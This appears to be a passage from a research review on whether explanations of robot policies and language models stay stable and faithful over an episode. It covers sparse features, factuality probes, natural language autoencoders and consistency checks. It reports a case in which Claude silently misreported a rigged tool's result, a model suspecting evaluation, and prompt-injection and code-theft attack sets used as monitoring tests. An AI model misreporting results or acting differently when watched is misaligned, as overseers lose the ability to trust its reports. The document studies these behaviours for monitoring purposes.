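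Some of these losses may come from how the researchers inserted the reconstruction. In a variant of OpenVLA, the damage from averaging disappeared when they wrote the reconstruction back differently. Jin and colleagues had a related problem with ordinary autoencoders, where a reconstruction that explained 99.9 per cent of the variance in OpenVLA's middle layer reduced the model's success rate to zero. Small reconstruction errors changed the selected action tokens, and the robot often stopped moving. The camera image then stayed the same, so the policy kept producing actions that left the robot still.

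### When the robot misjudges the scene

A robot sometimes misses an object when it closes its gripper, then moves the empty gripper to the object's destination anyway. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call this "state hallucination" because the policy continues as if it had achieved something it has not. They looked for sparse features in OpenVLA and π0.5 that become active around such moments.

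For each feature, they took its highest strength during an episode and averaged these peaks over three groups of episodes. The score for a link with misjudged states is

P_h − ½(P_s + P_f)

where P_h is the average peak in failed episodes with a misjudged state, P_s in successful episodes without one, and P_f in other failures. They calculated it separately for different parts of the image, such as the gripper and the target object.

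Using the peak instead of the average keeps brief features visible. A feature with a strength of 1 for 10 of 200 timesteps and 0 for the rest averages 0.05, half the average of a feature that stays at 0.1, but its peak is ten times as high. However, long episodes offer more chances for a high peak, and failed runs tend to be long. Including the other failures in the comparison should remove some of this bias.

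The highest-scoring features stayed weak in successful runs and rose sharply around the misjudged grasp, transport or placement. Lee and colleagues then retrained the policies to weaken five of these features and strengthen five linked to success. The share of OpenVLA's episodes with a misjudged state fell from 70 to 44 per cent, and the share that succeeded without one rose from 16 to 52 per cent. For π0.5, tested on different tasks, the share with a misjudged state fell from 40 to 23 per cent, and the share that succeeded without one rose from 39 to 52 per cent. On a physical robot arm, the share that succeeded without a misjudgement rose by an average of 20 percentage points.

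These improvements suggest that the features are related to the failures, but retraining changes much more than a few features. Comparing these policies with ones retrained on randomly chosen features would be a stricter test. The label also describes only behaviour. The gripper closed without touching anything, but this does not show that the network represented the object as held.

Alternatively, the policy may have been moving to a remembered place. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert during one task and inserted them step by step while the robot was supposed to do another. In simulation, the robot followed the recorded task's path 99.6 per cent of the time. In tests with a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording. With the recorded activations inserted, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials, and closed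 its gripper on air if nothing was there. Without them it went to the object, so the policy normally uses its camera. But a feature that is active whenever the arm reaches for a cup may represent the cup's usual location, and an observer could not tell this from ordinary runs.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, try to tell whether a robot misjudged a position or decided to act too early. They name features after facts, such as "gripper near the bowl", and intentions, such as "gripper closing next". A name has to hold almost every time the feature is active, including in episodes they did not use to choose the name. If "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not, their system reports that the robot decided to close the gripper too early, not that it misjudged where the bowl was.

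The feature being active is better evidence here than it being inactive. The naming rule guarantees that the gripper is usually near the bowl when the feature is active, but the feature can also be inactive at many moments when the gripper is near the bowl. The network may represent the same fact through other features.

Ahmed and colleagues also treat flicker as information about the agent. For every named feature, their monitor records whether it is active, how much of the time it has been active over three periods, and how often it has recently switched on or off. A linear model combines these numbers into a warning score. In one failed run, the feature for moving the arm down kept switching on and off while the arm hovered above the table. This could well reflect real changes in the policy's intended action. The autoencoder applies no top-k rule, which removes one artificial cause of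 flicker, but the monitor counts any strength above zero as active, so a feature can still flicker when its strength is close to zero.

On π0.5, the monitor separated failures from successes slightly better than one using the full activations (AUROC 0.991 compared with 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and raised half as many false alarms. The monitor used all the numbers together, so this result does not show how much the switching rate contributed. Ahmed and colleagues also tested the names by holding single features at a high value in OpenVLA. For 12 of 14 types of movement, the arm then made the named movement in at least 92 per cent of steps, up from at most 25 per cent.

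### Persistent features can describe symptoms

Some features stay active because the robot is stuck. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tracked 2,048 features through 500 OpenVLA episodes, about half of them successful. In some episodes, feature 480 rose sharply and then stayed high. Of the 30 episodes in which it was strongest, 29 failed. While it was high, the robot was usually almost motionless beside the object it should have picked up.

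That plateau is steady and easy to interpret, but it appears only after the failure has begun, so Rogers and colleagues examined the rise instead. In three failed attempts to put coffee pots on a stove, the feature rose when the gripper touched a pot but did not carry it away. The activations came from the network's first layer, averaged over the image, so the feature may only reflect how the camera image looks when the robot stalls.

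They also tested whether the features could predict failure early enough to be useful. For each failed run, they let the policy try again from saved simulator states. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which at most about 10 per cent of these attempts succeed. Before that point, a predictor using 40-step averages of the features had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 using the full activations, a difference well within the uncertainty. At a middle alarm threshold, the feature-based predictor caught 55 per cent of failures before the point of no return, typically 160 steps ahead, and raised a false alarm in 25 per cent of successful runs.

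A feature that predicts what the robot will do next would be more useful than one that indicates a stall. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) looked for such features in seven robot policies. Three were ordinary VLAs, and four were world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. LingBot-VA predicts future images before it acts, Cosmos Policy predicts images and actions together, and FastWAM and VLA-JEPA use scene prediction only during training.

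Mai and colleagues described every feature by seven numbers, including the length of its active periods and how well it predicted later actions. Two further measures compare a feature with the future:

- The future consistency score takes the feature's direction and finds its highest cosine similarity to the network's activations over the next several steps. It then averages the result over all steps at which the feature is active.
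- Horizon stability is the share of a feature's active steps after which it is still active h steps later, averaged over several values of h.

A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples then sorted the features into three types. Memorised features are specific to particular episodes, reactive features represent the present, and predictive features predict later states or actions. The table compares features of the current observation, which all seven policies have. It also gives the average length of the path along which the robot pushed objects it should have left alone.

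| Policy | Predictive features | Path of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 17.0% | 0.174 |
| VLA-JEPA | 13.2% | 0.036 |
| FastWAM | 4.0% | 0.673 |
| Cosmos Policy | 2.7% | 0.017 |
| π0.5 | 1.2% | 0.687 |
| π0 | 0.8% | 0.814 |
| X-VLA | 0.3% | 0.736 |

All four world-action models had more predictive features than the VLAs. In LingBot-VA's separate representation of imagined images, 53.2 per cent of features were predictive. Mai and colleagues link predictive features to more careful handling of objects, but say the evidence shows only an association. That association is weak even across these seven policies, since Cosmos Policy disturbed other objects least but had few predictive features. LingBot-VA ran on only one group of LIBERO tasks.

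The two future measures also don't reliably distinguish anticipation from persistence. A feature that is always active has the highest possible horizon stability without predicting anything. If the scene hardly changes, a feature that describes it now will also resemble the activations five steps later. The timing of a feature's activity is better evidence of anticipation. In two recorded runs, predictive features tended to become active before or during the transition to a new phase, such as from grasping to carrying, while reactive ones were active within a phase.

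### Records of whole runs

A language-model agent leaves a written record of its messages, tool calls and results, which can mark events as the path of a gripper does for a robot. Chaduvula and colleagues compared such records with attributions. Their agents handled 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-search tasks. GPT-5 read each record and noted which of six rules the agent had broken, such as choosing the right tool or tracking the situation consistently.

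In the airline tasks, the agent lost track of the situation in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. It succeeded in 37.5 per cent of the runs where it lost track, compared with 73.5 per cent of the others. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs (45 per cent) than in failed ones (32 per cent), perhaps because the agents in those runs attempted more complicated operations. Only two of the web tasks were completed successfully, too few for a comparison.

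To compute the attributions, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks and applied SHAP to it. Staying true to the user's intent had the highest average score, 0.47, followed by keeping track of the situation at 0.42.

The conclusion that attributions cannot locate the error in a particular run is plausible, but the experiment hardly tests it. SHAP explained the small model's predictions, not the agent's actions, and each run had only one mark per rule. Attributions computed at each tool call might have done better. The sample is also small, and the reported figures do not quite agree. The percentages imply 31 successful airline runs and 19 failures, but the reported totals are 28 and 22.

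The records show a kind of failure that a series of attributions could miss. Chaduvula and colleagues describe airline runs in which every early step looks reasonable, but the agent's understanding of the booking slowly diverges from the actual booking. Each action may make sense given the agent's notes, so explanations of neighbouring steps could agree until the final call fails.

### A factuality probe in a long conversation

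A probe for truth might be expected to reveal drift in an agent's picture of the world. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a probe keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. The model only talks, and each timestep is one turn, consisting of a user's message and the model's reply. Most experiments use Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

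To build the probe, the researchers wrote yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They gave the model each question once with each answer and recorded its activation as it processed the answer, so the probe covers false answers as well as those the model would choose itself. They then trained a logistic regression on 90 per cent of the questions to distinguish true answers from false ones, and tested it on the remaining 10 per cent.

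Let φ(q, a) be the probe's raw score for answer a to question q, with higher values meaning "more factual". The margin over a set of questions is

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ the false one. If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin therefore means that, overall, the probe rates false answers as more factual than true ones. If a conversation lowers all scores by the same amount, the margin stays the same. This is useful because the scores of true and false answers alike drifted downwards in one of the conversations.

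Lampinen and colleagues first tried a children's game. The user announces "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and then two example questions with reversed answers follow. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A similar probe for ethics also reversed. The model's answers to general questions fell from 99 to 12 per cent correct, so the probe may have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give.

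To correct for this, they added opposite-day versions of the questions, labelled by their real answers, to the training data for a new probe, so that its direction would indicate the truth whether or not the game was on. They then inserted two finished conversations into the model's context as if the model had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

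For general questions, the new probe's margin stayed roughly the same through both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative. The model's answers changed in the same way:

| Questions | Correct without a conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
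| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The researchers count denying conscious experience as the factual answer, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions are less open to this objection.

The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network's layers, as soon as a probe could detect factuality, and remained in the later layers. It also occurred when Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation instead of receiving a finished script. Contrast-Consistent Search, an unsupervised method, did no better. After a conversation, it often performed worse than chance on the relevant questions, and sometimes on general ones too.

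The reversal was somewhat weaker in the smaller, 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion version showed hardly any. This may be an effect of size, or the smallest model may be worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B, from a different developer, reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance level from the start, so the researchers could not test it on the conversations.

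In the last experiment, Lampinen and colleagues built a separate probe from the model's activation just before the answer and shifted its activations along the probe's direction. Without a conversation, this made the model answer "yes" more often, but after the chakra conversation it made the model answer "no" more often. The test at steps 50 and 500 in the car example was meant to detect this kind of change in a direction's effect. After the consciousness conversation, the shift had its usual effect, so a direction that works in one long context may not work in another.

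### Belief, role or a faulty probe

One interpretation is that the conversation changed what the model believes. The answers and the internal readings moved together, and only on the relevant questions, as one would expect if the model had been persuaded. Lampinen and colleagues cite related work that also uses the language of belief. In *Accumulating context changes the beliefs of language models* (2025), Geng and colleagues study how context shifts the beliefs that models express.

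The strongest evidence against a lasting change of belief comes from a scripted argument. Two copies of a language model debate whether they are conscious, one for and one against, and Gemma processes the script as each speaker in turn. After a few turns, the factuality readings reverse each time the speaker changes.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions moved much of the way back but did not become positive. Oddly, the margin for general questions fell, although about 95 per cent of the answers to them were still correct. So a probe reading can also change with little change in behaviour.

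Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the model is playing a role and that its activations reorganise to fit. Their evidence includes the weak effect of fiction. When the context contained a story the user had asked for, about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings hardly moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious moved them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did, so reading about an idea is evidently not enough to move them much. But this result does not rule out a change of belief, since an obvious story would not normally persuade even a reader who was open to persuasion. Either account could also explain why scripted and real conversations gave similar results.

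Work on personas makes the role interpretation more plausible. Lampinen and colleagues cite *The assistant axis* (2026), by Lu and colleagues, as showing that a model's activations reflect the persona it has been prompted to play. They also cite Bigelow and colleagues, who in 2025 interpreted changes of this kind as updates to the model's beliefs about hidden properties of its context. The two ideas are compatible, because a model might update its beliefs about the conversation, such as what sort of character is speaking, without changing its beliefs about the world, such as whether chakras exist.

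The remaining possibility is that the probe never measured truth. Opposite day reversed the original probe's readings, so that probe clearly did not. Training on opposite-day examples removed that error, but truth and the expected answer can differ in many other ways. A probe for "what this speaker would assert" would produce all the main results: stable readings on general facts, reversed readings on chakras, and swings during the argument. The stable readings on general facts do show that long conversations don't simply break the probe.

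This is hard to distinguish from role-play, because a probe for what the speaker would assert should change whenever the role does. The two differ in whether the network also keeps a representation of what is true outside the role. One could test for this by asking the model, midway through the chakra conversation, to grade a stranger's exam on the same subject. If the grades were correct and another direction in the activations predicted them, the model would still have the knowledge and the probe would have missed it.

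The main probe reads the activation after an answer is already in the text, so Lampinen and colleagues could not easily test whether what it measures influences what the model says. The steering experiment does not settle this, because it used a different position in the text and a different direction. They also cannot rule out that asking the question itself changes the role, and they have not identified the mechanism behind the reversal. They studied only a few conversations, which they chose for being dramatic.

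A fixed label can become wrong during a long episode, and for anyone monitoring the agent, this matters more than which of these interpretations is correct. Sparse features have the same problem, because naming one assumes that its meaning stays the same throughout. Periodic checks on general facts would have missed the error, because the probe still worked on those. The checks have to use questions about whatever the agent has been discussing, with independently established answers.

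## Stability over time as evidence of faithfulness

Someone watching an agent rarely has independent answers to check its explanations against, so they may be tempted to trust a claim more when it appears at successive steps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this heuristic on natural language autoencoders, which describe a language model's activations in English.

### Are recurring claims more often true?

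In these autoencoders, a verbalizer turns an activation into text and a reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. The verbalizer is not given the original text that produced the activation, so anything it writes about the original text comes from the activation or from guesswork.

Before the reconstruction training, both parts learn from summaries written by another language model. That model was instructed to describe several features of a text, the last being its final few words. The part of an explanation about the final words should therefore change at almost every token, while the parts about genre and topic should last longer.

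In the recurrence experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, including one about Korean historical records, and generated an explanation for each of the last ten tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the final token's explanation into claims and judged whether the text supported each one. The researchers then counted how many of the nine earlier explanations contained each claim. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

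One plausible reason is that invented details vary. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the person's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the text gave somebody's real name, but it called the person Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell in quick succession. If explanations at successive tokens varied in the same way, they would repeat the theme but give different names.

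But claims may recur partly because they are vague. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and a theme normally lasts for ten tokens. The claim "This is about Korean history" is both more likely to be true and more likely to recur than a claim that the text mentions a particular king. Comparing only equally specific claims would show whether recurrence itself is evidence that a claim is true.

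The experiment also covers only claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their result does not extend to claims about the model's reasoning, such as that it suspects a test. These claims may be true for less time, since a model might register a contradiction at a single token, while a text about Korean history stays on its subject for ten.

### When a claim first appears

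In one case from the same study, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Explanations from earlier tokens suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

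An independent method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, confirmed that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 in advance and relied on it more than on the tool's result. This supports the account of where the answer came from but does not test the claim about deception.

If a claim is missing from earlier explanations, that is also only weak evidence that the model had no such thought. In a different test, Claude wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the suspicion was missing from the explanations for the tokens right next to that remark. Rerunning the verbalizer on the tokens just before and after a claim first appears would at least show whether the timing was due to chance in sampling.

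Persistence was more informative when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the message. The model still replied in Russian after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations persistently mentioned the language of the coming reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

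Their plot of these mentions averages over windows as long as 5 per cent of the transcript. Such averaging can make a claim seem to begin earlier than it did, so researchers should use the unsmoothed explanations to find when it first appears.

### How much a recurrence is worth

Some invented numbers show what recurrence can add. Suppose 60 per cent of claims are true, and that true claims recur 70 per cent of the time and false ones 30 per cent. The probability that a recurring claim is true is then

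0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.42 / 0.54 ≈ 0.78

A claim that does not recur is true with probability 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39. The gain comes entirely from the difference between the recurrence rates of true and false claims. If a shared bias makes false claims recur 70 per cent of the time, as often as true ones, a recurring claim is true with probability 0.42/0.70 = 0.6, the same as before checking for recurrence. If false claims recur 80 per cent of the time, recurrence lowers the probability to 0.57.

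The starting share of true claims matters just as much. Lek and colleagues tested the four natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models, and found that the source text supported only 7 to 24 per cent of the claims. Even at 24 per cent, with the same recurrence rates, a recurring claim has a 0.42 probability of being true, so it is still more likely to be false. Lek and colleagues' measure is strict because it counts a claim as a failure if the text neither supports nor contradicts it, and some of those claims might correctly describe what the model expected to come next.

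Explanations from neighbouring tokens also shouldn't be counted as independent evidence, because neighbouring tokens, like neighbouring timesteps of a drive, tend to produce the same errors. If nine earlier explanations were independent and all contained the claim, the odds that it is true would rise by a factor of (7/3)⁹, or about 2,050, and the probability would exceed 0.999. But ten measurements with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 determine an average only about as precisely as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 independent ones.

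Agreement can even come from something other than the evidence under examination. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes a language model that had to answer a question from passages containing too little information. It gave the same confident answer three times, with an agreement score of about 0.98, because it had learned that answer in training. A verbalizer could likewise fill a gap in an activation with the same fact learned in training at every token.

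An experimenter can estimate the effect of shared bias by checking how often a claim appears when it should be false. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. Models with different secrets read the same text, which contained none of the secret words. Explanations named a model's own secret at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another model's secret at no more than 2.8 per cent. A mention was therefore at least four times as common when it was true, and the difference could not have come from the text. But at least three quarters of the explanations did not contain the true word, so a rule that accepted only claims found at more than half of positions would have rejected it.

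The same study shows that a frequent claim can be misleading. In a collection of attempts to steal an access code, threat-related explanations appeared at 68 to 86 per cent of positions, but were less common inside the attack than outside it. The model had instructions to protect the code, so explanations mentioned protecting it even when nobody was attacking. In another collection, where the attack was an instruction hidden in a document, threat-related explanations were 13 to 66 times as common inside the hidden instruction as outside it.

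### Repeating the same reading

Rerunning an explanation on a single activation is a different test from checking whether it recurs across tokens. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. They asked each oracle for a secret word 20 times and measured agreement as the share of runs that gave its most common answer. In comparisons between a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct one had higher agreement 72 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the oracle.

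This is fairly good evidence that consistency can indicate truth, in a case where the answer was a fact stored in the model and absent from the text. But the level of agreement depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a language model's answers are. For one oracle, the average gap between agreement and accuracy was 48 percentage points at a low temperature and 15 points at a higher one. Accuracy was about 23 per cent at both, so the extra agreement at the low temperature did not make the answers more reliable.

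When the activation oracles were wrong, they often answered "secret" or "password", words that fit the question regardless of what the activation contained. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) checks for this type of problem by giving an oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text. If the oracle's answers stay the same, it is probably relying on the tokens rather than on how the model interpreted the earlier text.

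### Independent tests of natural language autoencoders

There have been several independent tests of these autoencoders since their release in May 2026. The results consistently indicate that the texts carry information from the activations, but give little reason to trust the individual claims the texts make.

Lek and colleagues gave another language model only the explanations for the released autoencoders. It picked the true continuation of the source text from ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time, even though the source did not support most of the claims in the explanations. When they trained new autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation between reconstruction quality and an index of these problems was between 0.78 and 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims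 stayed roughly constant during training for the Claude models.

Lek and colleagues also tried a reward that depends on the whole range of activations that fit a text, not just on one reconstruction. This limited the growth of unsupported claims without losing much useful information. They cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different initial training reconstructed activations about equally well but produced explanations that differed in plausibility.

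*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced individual claims in explanations with false ones and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. With a released autoencoder, it clearly got worse for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also usually missed a topic that Dingeto knew the activations contained. Paraphrasing an explanation did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it, so the reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the general subject. Training therefore does little to discourage a false detail, and nothing prevents the same false detail from recurring.

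Dingeto found a worse problem in small artificial worlds where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of these codes. If "the door is red" came to stand for some other fact, the sentence could recur for as long as that fact held, even though the sentence itself was false every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders and found little sign of them, since translating explanations into French or reordering their points hardly affected reconstruction.

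*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an early result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's explanations were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took this accuracy mainly as a sign that the conversion from activation to text and back was working. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that identifying an activation is not the same as describing it.

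In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging evidence by changing the activations directly. They computed combinations such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" and gave the result to the verbalizer. At the position of the word, 80 to 87 per cent of the explanations named the expected word, here "queen", and almost none named the subtracted word, so the verbalizer was responding to the activation rather than just listing related words.

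The test was repeated at the formatting tokens that follow the word in a chat. At the token that names the next speaker's role, no model's explanations contained any of the words. At the newline right after it, the expected word reappeared in 87 per cent of explanations for the largest model. A correct claim can therefore disappear for one token and return, only because the activation at that token contains other information.

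### Stability without faithfulness

Designers can make explanations more stable without making them more faithful, by smoothing or averaging them or by using a method that largely ignores the model. Smoothing does not always improve stability, as Dokme and Vishwanath found with their video features.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. A model that responds smoothly to its inputs therefore already has robust explanations. For other models, one can explain a smoothed version, whose output for each input is an average of the original model's outputs for nearby inputs. This makes the explanations more robust, but they now describe a somewhat different model. Tan and Tian proved for SmoothGrad that robustness and faithfulness can conflict, and found the same conflict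 in experiments with six explanation methods.

The car that brakes at −4 metres per second squared below a gap of ten metres shows how this happens. The ordinary gradient of its action with respect to the gap is zero at both 10.1 and 15 metres. If we average the action over gaps with normally distributed noise of one metre, the gradient is about 1.6 per metre at the threshold and practically zero at 15 metres, which correctly shows where the gap matters, as the ordinary gradient did not. With noise of five metres, the gradient is 0.32 at the threshold and 0.19 at 15 metres. The explanation now changes much less with the gap, but it overstates the gap's influence at 15 metres, where a change of a metre or two has no effect on the action.

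An explanation can also be stable because the input images change little. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the trained model at all. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Randomizing the weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but randomizing the upper layers hardly changed those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The maps from these two guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the network.

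An explanation's stability can come from the observations rather than the policy. For example, an edge detector applied to a car's camera would produce steady outlines for a whole drive, whatever policy was driving. To measure this effect, an experimenter can give the same recorded episode to the trained policy and to a copy with random weights, then compare how stable their explanations are. If they are equally stable, the stability is not evidence about what the trained policy learned.

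Later work questioned these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the conclusions were artefacts of the tasks, and got different results on specially designed tasks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, pointed out that strong activations in the lower layers often stay influential even when the layers above them are randomised, so a faithful map may keep some of its structure. They also showed that uninformative noise maps score very well on these tests. Randomisation can show that a method ignores much of the model, but it is a poor way to rank methods.

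### Consistency in a robot's reasoning

Some driving models write out their reasoning before they act. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026), the model writes a description of the scene, a justification for its next move, and a decision such as "yield" or "keep lane", then outputs a path. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs of elements, such as the camera image against the description and the justification against the path. They count the reasoning as consistent only if every pair passes.

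Consistency is provably necessary for faithfulness in a strict sense. Suppose a model's description determines its justification, the justification determines its decision, and the decision alone determines its path. A perfect judge that checks whether each part follows from the ones before it will always pass such reasoning. But passing doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model could choose its path directly from the image and then write a consistent explanation for it.

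The proof depends on what counts as "following from". A model might treat a cyclist ahead as a reason to accelerate, and then accelerate. Its justification would describe the real cause of the action, but a judge looking for sensible connections would reject it. Consistency in the ordinary sense is therefore necessary for faithfulness only if the model also reasons sensibly.

All of these checks apply to the reasoning at one timestep. Extending them over an episode would still not show that the explanations are faithful, since a model that writes "the road is clear, so keep going" at 200 successive steps may have chosen its path without using that sentence at any of them.

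Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to recognise inconsistencies and used it as a reward. On about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, 61.4 per cent of the resulting model's responses were fully consistent, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model rewarded only for an accurate path. Its average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 compared with 4.17. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the consistency and had also provided labels for training the critic, so the comparison probably favours the new model. Gemini had agreed with the majority of human judges on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the pair.

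They then used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images and checked whether the reasoning and the path both responded. This is a better test of faithfulness because both ought to change when a hazard is added. One model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up. The model trained for consistency responded correctly in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for the best existing model. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the percentages correspond to about five scenes and three scenes, respectively. The experiment provides little evidence that training for consistency makes reasoning more faithful, and all the models failed in more than 90 per cent of the scenes.

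### Attention stability in a detector of unfaithful reasoning

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, use stability as one clue among several. Their detector, also called SIFT, estimates whether a language model's written reasoning describes how it reached its answer. It examines four properties of the model's internal activity:

- how much the activations change from layer to layer;
- how much they change from one step of the reasoning to the next;
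- whether the final answer is already readable in the first half;
- how much the model's attention to earlier tokens shifts between steps.

They call the last property attention stability and compute it as

(1/(T − 1)) Σ_(t=1…T−1) JSD(A_t, A_(t+1))

where A_t is the distribution of attention at step t, averaged over layers and attention heads, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Despite the name, a higher value means less stable attention. The detector learns how to combine the four properties, so its results don't show that steady attention by itself indicates faithful reasoning. Mohammad and colleagues caution that large changes in the activations do not prove that a model is really reasoning, and that small ones do not prove that its reasoning is made up.

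A detector should give the same verdict when someone merely paraphrases the reasoning. The study's main finding is that, across 14,996 pieces of reasoning, more than 80 per cent of the instability in verdicts came from random seeds rather than from changes such as paraphrasing. The researchers had predicted a much larger role for those changes. SIFT cut the rate of unwanted changes in verdict by 64 per cent compared with the best single detector. But when SIFT and a simple combination of detectors each gave verdicts on 70 per cent of cases, they scored 0.64 and 0.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

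Averaging is appropriate here because rerunning does not change whether a piece of reasoning is faithful. An agent's reasons, however, may change from one timestep to the next.

Mohammad and colleagues also require a detector's verdict to change when an edit makes faithful reasoning unfaithful, or the reverse. Their score is 2SC/(S + C), multiplied by the share of cases on which the detector gives a verdict. S is the share of verdicts that stay the same when they should, and C is the share that change when they should. A detector that always gives the same verdict has an S of 1 and a C of 0, so it scores zero.

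### Testing at moments of calm and moments of change

The same score can serve for an agent's explanations if experimenters combine it with interventions. An episode supplies both calm moments, when the action and the internal activation hardly change, and moments when the agent does something new. Both need testing. A steady explanation during a calm period may be wrong throughout, or its meaning may have changed, as it did for the factuality probe whose readings reversed during a conversation. A protocol could have the following steps:

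1. Choose the moments from the recorded observations, actions and activations, without looking at the explanations. Include some at which the activation jumps but the action stays the same, because the agent may have changed its strategy.
2. Rerun the explanation method at each moment to measure the noise floor.
3. Make small, realistic edits that leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, including its responses to further edits. The explanation should stay within the noise floor.
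4. Change whatever the explanation identifies as the cause. The action should change in the way the explanation implies, and the explanation should change with it.
5. Make an equally large edit to something the explanation treats as unimportant. The action should stay about the same.
6. Repeat the tests with a constant explanation, and with the same method applied to a policy with random weights.

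For a driving agent, the edits might look like this:

| Moment | Explanation | Edit | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm: the car waits behind a lorry | It waits because of the lorry | Remove the lorry | The car moves off |
| Calm: the car waits behind a lorry | It waits because of the lorry | Repaint the lorry | Neither the action nor the explanation changes |
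| Change: the car starts to brake | It brakes because the gap has shrunk | Restore the previous gap | The car stops braking and the earlier explanation returns |
| Change: the car starts to brake | It brakes because the gap has shrunk | Restore a sign that has just left the picture | The car still brakes |

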